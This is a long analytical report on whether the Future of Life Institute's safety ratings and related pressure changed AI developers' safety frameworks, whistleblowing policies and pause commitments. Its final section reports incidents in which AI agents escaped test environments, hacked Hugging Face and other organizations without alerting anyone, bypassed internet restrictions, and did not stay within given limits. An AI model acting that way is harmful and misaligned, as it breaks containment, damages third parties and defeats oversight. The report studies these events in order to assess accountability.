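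Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, did not follow the Future of Life Institute's advice to publish a safety framework. All six companies in the index's first edition had pledged to publish one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and in July 2025 the Institute asked Z.ai to keep that promise. In July 2026 the Institute found that the company still had no framework, even though it is the only developer that has answered all four questionnaires. In December 2025 the Institute had also noted Z.ai's statement that it was working on a plan for existential risk. In July 2026 Z.ai got an F in that domain, and the Institute described its approach of deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

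Anthropic moved in the opposite direction from part of the Future of Life Institute's advice. In December 2025 the institute urged the company to replace the loosely worded thresholds in its safety framework with measurable ones and to make its safeguards more concrete. Anthropic could easily have done so when it then issued a third version of the framework. But in 2026 the institute repeated its request for measurable thresholds and criticized the new version for loosening Anthropic's pledge to pause. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 illustrates the problem with the thresholds. The company gave two reasons for concluding that the model could not yet automate AI research. The first was that the pace of progress had not doubled for a sustained period, which outsiders could in principle check. The second was its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment that the model was not close to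 replacing senior researchers, based on conversations with staff and observation of their work.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks nevertheless rose from C+ to B-. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, although the Institute reported that Meta had also weakened its pledge to pause. Reviewers grade the framework as a whole, and both companies had added detail elsewhere, including a commitment by Anthropic to third-party audits. This is a defensible way to grade a document, but it means that a company can withdraw its most important promise and still get a better grade for its framework. A developer's management would reasonably conclude that adding detail to a framework raises its grade more reliably than breaking a promise lowers it.

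The most demanding requests have had the least effect. Reviewers called for third-party validation of risk assessments in 2024, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Uplift trials have become rarer for the models that the Institute grades. In July 2025 the reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to have run one on its flagship model. In 2026 none of the nine companies had run one on the model under review, although Anthropic had run two on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had run one that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

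### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Between December 2025 and July 2026 Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

Meta's rise to fourth place makes its improvement look larger than it was. In December 2025 xAI, Z.ai and Meta were within 0.07 points of one another. xAI and Z.ai then fell, so Meta would have reached fourth place even if its own score had not changed. Its score rose by 0.22, with the largest gain in information sharing (D- to D+), despite a new indicator on safety incidents, under which reviewers were invited to consider a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

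The rating is one possible reason for the improvement, and there are at least two others. California's SB 53 requires large developers, under threat of penalties, to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. The law was already in force when Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, April 2026). Meta's AI work had also come under new leadership, after which the Institute's reviewers noticed a change in the company's attitude to risk. What Meta published is consistent with both the July 2025 advice and the requirements of SB 53.

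A more specific request helps separate these explanations. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked Google DeepMind to publish test results for models without their safety guardrails, because guardrails can hide what a model can do. The 2026 evidence table on testing methods lists such models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but not for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Elsewhere in the report, the Institute credits the three leading companies as a group with this practice, so the gap may only be in the documentation. Meta and xAI seem to have adopted the practice even though the Institute's request was not addressed to them. They may have read the advice to Google, but it is at least as likely that they copied what the leading developers already did.

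Completing the questionnaire is the only part of Meta's improvement that can clearly be credited to the index. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked Meta to complete it, and Tegmark told the press that Meta was the only American company that had not. Meta completed the next one. No law required this, and the request was specific to the index. It was also the least demanding of the Institute's requests to Meta, which included more caution about releasing model weights and a stronger internal body to oversee safety.

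xAI lost 0.52 points. Its grades fell most in information sharing (C to D) and governance (D to F), two domains in which reviewers depend heavily on what the company tells them, so its failure to answer the questionnaire probably hurt it by more than the loss of one indicator. The reviewers also found real weaknesses. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 included no tests of the model's ability to do AI research, and its framework did not specify what would happen if a model crossed a threshold. They cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors, but this can't explain the fall, because xAI already had an F for current harms.

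Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, lost 0.30 points on average over the same period, and DeepSeek lost more than xAI. If their average loss reflects stricter grading of weaker companies, xAI's own conduct would explain perhaps 0.2 points of its fall. This comparison is crude because it uses only three companies, which work under different laws. The 2026 grade is also a poor test of how xAI responded to the December recommendations, because xAI published its Grok 4.1 documentation in November 2025, before they came out.

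Nothing in the record suggests that xAI feared an F or acted because of one. It had also declined to send Stanford a transparency report. Meta and xAI received similar grades and advice in 2025, but only Meta, which had new leadership and a major new model to document, improved. Those two factors seem to explain the improvement better than any difference in the pressure on the companies.

### Objections to the index

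The Future of Life Institute concedes that missing documents can look the same as bad practice. Companies control what they disclose, so reviewers often can't tell a company that runs no tests from one that keeps its tests private. The Institute therefore chooses indicators on which public evidence differs between companies, uses its questionnaire to fill gaps, and leaves out some important subjects, such as spending on security against the theft of model weights. This helps, but reviewers still have to decide how to treat missing evidence. In the governance domain, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F.

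**The grades depend on the reviewers' discretion.** The Institute says it uses no fixed weights so that experts can emphasize what they consider most critical, and it admits that this conflicts with consistency. Fixed weights would also have problems, because a company could collect points on easy items. Keeping individual grades secret is harder to defend. If the Institute published them without names, outsiders could see whether a D reflected agreement or an average of a B and an F, and whether a score had changed because one reviewer left.

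**The grader is an advocacy group.** Axios pointed out that the Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The Institute replies that the reviewers, not its staff, assign the grades, and that it picks them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But the Institute chooses the indicators and compiles the evidence. Since December 2025, one indicator has been whether a company endorsed the Institute's public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's questionnaire. If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, so they can't account for the large gaps in the table, but they do give a low-scoring company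 an easy reason to dismiss its grade.

Stanford's team also ranked Anthropic first among the companies that both groups scored, and it put Mistral and xAI near the bottom. Both rankings reward openness, so their agreement is only mild reassurance about bias and doesn't prove that the safest company comes first.

**The indicators and the panel have changed between editions.** The four editions used 42, 33, 35 and 37 indicators, and the largest break is between the first and the second. For December 2025, the Future of Life Institute kept 32 indicators, dropped two robustness tests that it could not repeat on new models, and added three. In 2026 it kept all 35 and added two. The institute says the indicators are now largely stable, which is fair. The panel has changed more. Four reviewers have served on all four editions, but two people left before the 2026 edition and one joined. In a panel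 of seven or eight, that is enough to shift an average.

Mistral, which came last, complained to Axios that the index puts open models at a disadvantage. It is the only company whose reply appears in the article. It argued that businesses that download its models decide for themselves which safety controls they need, and that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. Some indicators do favor closed models. One covers protection against people retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very difficult to provide once anyone can download the weights. In 2024 the reviewers also criticized Meta for releasing its weights. However, Mistral also got an F for its safety framework and its governance, and a company can publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy however it distributes its models. Meta had a published framework in 2025,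 when the Institute was still asking it to be more cautious about releasing weights.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

Two smaller projects have rated the same companies, and the Institute has used material from both.

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates only the companies' published safety frameworks. It looks at how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. This narrower scope makes the ratings more consistent, but a good score doesn't show that the company follows its framework.

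In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute incorporated SaferAI's assessments into the safety frameworks domain of its index. From December 2025 it kept SaferAI's criteria but had its own panel do all the scoring, and Google DeepMind's grade in that domain rose from D+ to C+. Google may have improved its framework, but the change in scoring could also have contributed. In 2026 SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind its ratings. Both groups criticize developers' frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds, but because of this overlap they are largely applying the same test to the same documents.

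AI Lab Watch is a website by Zach Stein-Perlman that evaluates what leading developers do to prevent catastrophes. He also runs AISafetyClaims.org, which examines companies' safety claims. The Future of Life Institute took its list of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch. In December 2025 the Institute described the two sites as regularly providing detailed evaluations, with the latest updates in September 2025. In July 2026 it gave the same September dates and said the sites had offered inspiration. It did not say why Stein-Perlman had not updated them since. Its staff added research published after his last update and covered companies that he had not tracked.

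## Whistleblowing policies: one demand followed from low score to publication

Raters ask developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. Doing so costs almost nothing, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. Most of the other changes raters ask for are expensive or loosely defined, which makes it hard to trace a company's later conduct to the request.

### What a policy contains and who wants to read it

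The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies on 29 items, most of which it took from the international standard ISO 37002, other international guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive. A policy that scores well protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It offers several ways to report, at least one of them anonymous, and sets deadlines for a reply. It lists the forms of retaliation the company forbids and makes clear that no confidentiality agreement can stop someone from reporting a safety concern. Some items are specific to AI, such as protection for a person who reports that the company broke its own safety framework or misled outside testers.

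An employee who sees a danger in an unreleased model may be one of the few people able to warn anyone, and will usually tell the company first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US securities regulator, the SEC. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers had first raised their concerns internally, as had the people in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The second figure shows that internal reporting is not safe by default, though it would be high in any case because most people report internally first.

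If a whistleblowing policy is private, journalists and job applicants can't find out what protection it gives, and some staff may not know either. AIWI says on its campaign page, *AI Companies*, that many of the insiders it interviewed did not know or understand their employer's reporting system, though it gives no numbers. It also argues that these policies contain no trade secrets, and that companies such as ASML and Heineken publish theirs.

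### From OpenAI's exit agreements to Anthropic's policy

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy first, after a scandal over its exit agreements. These agreements, which became public in May 2024, barred departing employees from criticizing the company and put at risk equity they had already earned. In July, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever barring such reports and published its policy in October.

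| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2024 | OpenAI opens an anonymous hotline for staff |
| May to July 2024 | OpenAI's exit and confidentiality agreements become public |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its policy |
| July 2025 | The Future of Life Institute finds only OpenAI's policy public in full; AIWI starts its campaign |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| By 18 December 2025 | Anthropic publishes one of its policies |
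| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 12 January 2026 | OpenAI publishes a revised policy |
| June 2026 | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral still have no public policy |

OpenAI (2026) dates its announcement 12 January 2026, when the company released the revised version. A reader who relied on that page alone would date the first publication fifteen months too late.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published only fragments of their whistleblowing policies, such as a passage in a safety framework or a code of conduct. xAI had described its policy in answers to the Institute's questionnaire. That month AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign, which more than 35 people and groups signed. The campaign asks companies to publish their full policies, and then regular figures on how many reports they receive, how the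 cases end and what happens to the people who reported.

The campaign has ties to the index, which AIWI cites as evidence. The signatories listed by AIWI (2025) include the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, who sits on the panel that grades companies for the index. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, but he would not name the company.

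California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who tell the authorities about a breach of the Act or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation. Neither provision requires a company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer notes that the Act defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, and sets a higher threshold for the information it protects.

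Anthropic published only part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The published part covers breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, while other misconduct falls under policies it has not released. Staff report through an outside company's anonymous tool, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also judges whether a model can automate AI research. An employee who doubted that judgment would therefore be complaining to the person who made it. AIWI explains that complaints about the officer go to Anthropic's president instead. OpenAI has a similar weakness because its legal team helps handle reports and would also defend the company in any court case.

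No other developer has followed. Google told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it had a public policy and pointed to its code of conduct. The institute does not count the code as a public policy because it refers staff to internal policies that outsiders can't read. In the same survey, xAI confirmed that it had a private policy and left the space for its reasons blank.

### The scores, clause by clause

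The Future of Life Institute has scored the quality of AI developers' whistleblowing policies three times, on a scale from 0 to 10. It bases the scores on whatever evidence it has, which may be a published policy, a code of conduct or a company's answers to the questionnaire.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
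| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute also gave the ISO standard a score of 8.35, more than double the best company's score.

Much of the later rise in scores does not reflect better policies. OpenAI's score rose 1.2 points between July and December 2025, although its public policy had not changed since October 2024. Either the scoring became more generous or OpenAI filled in the questionnaire differently. Google DeepMind's score more than tripled over the same months, after it answered the questionnaire for the first time. Meta's more than doubled when it did the same in 2026. Google now outscores OpenAI even though it has not published its policy, because public access counts for little among the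 29 items.

The individual clauses moved even more erratically. The table gives the scores in the order July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone covered can easily find the policy | 0, 0, 10 | 8, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 |
| The company confirms receipt within seven days | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
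| Staff can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with investigators | 4, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 9, 10, 0 |
| Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports | 7, 10, 9 | 7, 7, 7 | 0, 7, 9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Staff may go to the press as a last resort | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The company checks for retaliation for a year after a case | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

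OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped from 10 to 0 on anonymous reporting in the same edition. Three companies are unlikely to have weakened the same clause at once, especially in the months after SB 53 began to require anonymous channels, so the Institute's scorers probably read the item more strictly. They seem to have become more lenient on protection for the people who handle reports, where all four companies rose from 0 to at least 8.

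Anthropic's scores on protection for going to the press are more informative. In December 2025 the company got 10, based largely on its own description of its policy. In 2026 the Institute scored the published document and gave it 0. One of Anthropic's unpublished policies may contain the protection, but outsiders can find this kind of gap only by reading the text. Google DeepMind kept its 10, which nobody outside the company can check against a document.

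A few gains look real. Anthropic's policy became easy to find, and OpenAI's revised policy earned full marks, up from zero, for confirming receipt within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Scores for the AI-specific clauses rose most, from 0.5 to 9 for Google DeepMind and from 0 to 8 for Meta. Part of Meta's gain may be for unfinished protocols, since the company told the Future of Life Institute that it was still developing its rules on AI risks.

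In all three rounds, every company scored zero for the year of checks for retaliation and for a rule on how long it keeps reports before deleting them. In 2026 no company scored anything for tracking how well its whistleblowing system worked or for an outside audit of it. These four items need staff time and leave records that a court could ask to see, while most of the items that improved need only a sentence in a document.

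### What moved each developer

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 because of press exposure. The first edition of the safety index came two months later, the campaign came nine months later, and SB 53 did not exist at the time. It is less clear how much the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements changed the policy itself, because the company had opened its anonymous hotline the month before those agreements became public.

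The law is the better explanation for OpenAI's revision in January 2026. The company announced it eleven days after SB 53 took effect, and the new deadlines for replying to staff fit the Act's requirement of monthly updates. Anthropic's example may also have mattered. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* describes the revision as following similar steps by Anthropic. That could explain why OpenAI advertised the change, when the law would have required only the change itself.

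Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy is the best evidence that outside criticism works. AIWI slightly overstated the case when it called Anthropic the first major AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal, since the governor had signed SB 53 eleven weeks earlier and the Act was two weeks from taking effect. The European Code of Practice also gives publishing the policy online as an example of a healthy risk culture. But neither the Act nor the Code requires publication, whereas both the index and the campaign had included that demand since July. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic said in its survey response, a few weeks before publishing, that it would share more soon.

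The rating and the campaign therefore probably contributed, although their demands and supporters overlap too much to say which mattered more. Anthropic acted before the issue had lost it any money. It disclosed an existing policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* had described an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy before the company released the whistleblowing policy.

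Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI faced the same rating, campaign and law as Anthropic but published no whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had already supported SB 53 and, in July 2024, renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, so the pressure seems to have worked on the company that was closest to agreeing with the demand.

Google DeepMind and Meta went no further than describing their policies in the Institute's questionnaire. Google also faced other critics, including the investor Trillium Asset Management, which had asked for a review of its whistleblowing policies. Meta is writing new protocols, probably more in response to the law than to outside pressure. They will let staff report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, wording nearly identical to SB 53's. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company answered when Transformer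 asked whether they would publish their policies. xAI has shown no response to any of the pressure.

### Whether publication changed how companies treat staff

Meta is the clearest case of a company whose score improved while its conduct stayed the same. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, and Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote it or disparage the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta says she signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. The ban was still in force in June 2026, shortly before the Institute doubled Meta's policy score. The score did reflect the problem in the clause on such agreements, where Meta has received 0 in every round.

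OpenAI's exit agreements appear to have changed. The company now tells the Future of Life Institute that it uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides have agreed not to criticize each other, and that its confidentiality clauses exempt reports to regulators. If that is accurate, OpenAI has changed its practice, most likely because of the 2024 press reports. In January 2026, the month of the revised whistleblowing policy, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination, and it is unclear from the public record whether her opposition played a part.

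The cases at Google are hard to interpret. An AI engineer claims that the company unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes this. A former sales employee alleged that the company retaliated against her for reporting a manager, but a London judge dismissed all her claims. Her case did not concern AI safety, so it is weak evidence about how Google would treat a researcher who warned about a model.

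The Institute found no publicly reported case of retaliation at Anthropic before or after the company published its whistleblowing policy. This is a good record, but publication can't have caused it. The Institute also found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which have published no policy, though this may only mean that nobody outside those companies has heard of any.

Alibaba's case shows the risk of relying on a written policy. Its code of ethics, filed with the SEC in 2014, promises not to retaliate against staff who report violations. An employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after her internal complaints brought no action. The company dismissed her in 2021, saying she had spread false information.

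Six months is too short to judge Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's revision, because cases surface slowly. A former Google director, for example, resigned in February 2024 and filed his complaint of retaliation in November 2025. Figures on how many people use the reporting channels, and how many of those people still work at the company a year later, would be quicker and more reliable evidence. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and it has informally shared some usage information with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. No major AI developer publishes such figures regularly, although AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

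## Pause commitments and actual pauses

Unlike publishing a whistleblowing policy, halting work on a new model can set a developer back months against its competitors, so a halt is the clearest form of restraint that goes against a developer's commercial interests. Some developers once promised in writing to stop if their safeguards fell behind. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened such promises, yet within weeks Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work.

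### How the promises changed

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models if our AI scaling outstrips our ability" to follow its own safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the promise as covering both development and release.

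Anthropic replaced this promise in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy. The revision that took effect on 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits Anthropic to delaying its work in two situations involving "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that have doubled the speed of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and it will delay until it matches them.

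These conditions will rarely hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading American developers are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A clear lead is therefore unlikely, and the Future of Life Institute's grades give little reason to expect that every competitor could show it had contained the risk. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and described this as no significant change (Anthropic, 2026). The clarification does not commit Anthropic to pausing, since every company already has that freedom.

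Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that pausing alone might make the world less safe. It said that if it stopped while competitors with weak protections carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

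Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons when it announced version 3.0. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that it was high. Federal politics had also turned towards competitiveness, and some of the strongest safeguards were more than any one company could put in place alone. The research organization RAND had judged its highest standard of security against theft of model weights "currently not possible".

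These arguments are serious, but the timing also suggests a less flattering explanation. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it dropped the old rule. Anthropic was open about the order of events, writing that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

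OpenAI had already added a clause about competitors when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

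OpenAI's wording is stricter than Anthropic's on this point. OpenAI can loosen its requirements only after a competitor has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic's first promise lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it is ahead. However, the online analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model at "Critical", the framework's highest danger level.

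The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four developers had made theirs depend on what competitors do. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Amodei, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators.

The Institute's reviewers wrote in July 2026 that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though the grades for Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks still rose. They asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse it. Neither appears to have done so, and there is no sign that OpenAI or Meta has restored its wording. None of the five changes in Anthropic's July revision affected the pause commitments, but the revision came too soon after the Institute's report to be a fair test of whether the company would respond. The closest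 thing to a new commitment is a roadmap of 19 October, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), in which Anthropic planned a policy on the speed of AI development. The roadmap followed a summer of security incidents, which explain the plan better than a rating does.

In June 2026 the developers held that a pause might be desirable if everyone took part. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. The Future of Life Institute objected that no company had committed to acting first and that the proposals did not specify what would trigger or end a pause.

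### The Hugging Face incident and the August pauses

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI brought in the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), the nonprofits found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and none had alerted a person. Other companies then reported incidents of their own, and the pauses followed.

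| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped or postponed | Length | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; longer for its largest planned training run | Hugging Face incident; a coming model's hacking ability |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Incidents reported in July |
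| 12 September | OpenAI | Stock market listing | Until 2027 | Safety concerns |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear whether it had ended by early December | Safety and security work |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorized behavior by the model |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training | A higher standard of safety |

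In its 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the halt to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the halt lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of its largest planned run to 28 August.

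The second cause deserves some weight because it suggests that a written threshold influenced a developer's actions. The effect was modest, since the halt did not delay Astra, OpenAI's most important product, for long. Astra was on the market by early September.

No one has reported that OpenAI had lost money over the incident by 18 August, so the pause came before a financial loss. But it came after an accident, which explains it better than outside criticism does. In July the Future of Life Institute had asked OpenAI to assess the risks of new models before using them widely inside the company. The August measures included securing OpenAI's research environments, but a company whose agents had just escaped from one would do that without a rater's advice.

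Anthropic reported its own incidents on 30 July, after staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The models were being tested without their normal safeguards, and in at least one case the test environment, supplied by another company, was set up incorrectly. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower pause, which covered outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments.

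More is known about the work Anthropic set aside for this pause than about what OpenAI set aside for its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. This requirement is better evidence of restraint than a pause of fixed length, because work resumes only once the problem is fixed.

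Axios also noted that the leading developers had settled on the milder word "pacing" and had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

Accidents don't always lead to pauses. Google disclosed on 18 September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test. Google does not appear to have announced a halt to training. According to WYSO, outside researchers found that a probably separate group of OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the open internet starting in May, and that the company seemed to know but never disclosed it. OpenAI did not respond to questions about this. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's first announced pause came not after this earlier incident, which it had kept quiet, but after the attack on Hugging Face, which became public and was also more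 serious.

### September: a resignation, two essays' worth of promises and a listing put off

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in a series of posts that spread widely. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and members of both parties in Congress responded. Three days later Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers. Siddiqui linked Altman's statement to the warnings, the resignations and the disclosures about escaped agents.

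On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), summarized the essay's three steps: companies should let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry should together govern the pace of AI, and the United States should seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised the same for OpenAI shortly afterwards, although critics later disputed how much access the evaluators got.

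Staff are the most likely source of pressure here. Coxon's resignation came four days before the essay, and both companies recruit from the same small pool of researchers. Amodei describes deliberately using this competition by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says the other companies then become "much more interested" in it. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice whether or not it decided their choice. Either way, researchers' opinions matter to these companies in a way that a C+ from a rater probably does not. The public reports on the Hugging Face attack, which had appeared only weeks before, may also have had an influence.

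Altman also told Fortune on 12 September that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until 2027, citing safety. The delay does not itself make models safer or slow research, but it could spare managers pressure from new shareholders who want quick releases. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to wait. More than 15 states had opened investigations into the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Josh Hawley had announced another on 10 September. OpenAI would have had to disclose these investigations to buyers of its shares, and could expect them to pay less as a result. Investors may therefore have influenced the decision without asking for anything. Whether the delay counts as costly restraint depends on how badly OpenAI needed the money, which a large private company can often raise elsewhere.

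OpenAI paused training a second time later that month. On 20 September an agent in a training task got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The incident also exposed users' images, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, which lists unauthorized access to government websites among the other breaches before the pause. OpenAI says that stopping hurt its competitive position but has not said by how much. Once again the pause followed an accident, with no reported financial loss, but this time the investigations were already under way, so fear of regulators is a more plausible motive than it was in August.

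OpenAI may also have given up less than it seemed to. In early September, heavy use of Astra left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing training frees computers that a developer in that position can use to serve paying customers. Siddiqui reported the shortage alongside Altman's talk of a pause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the shortage made pausing easier.

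On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorized behavior. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

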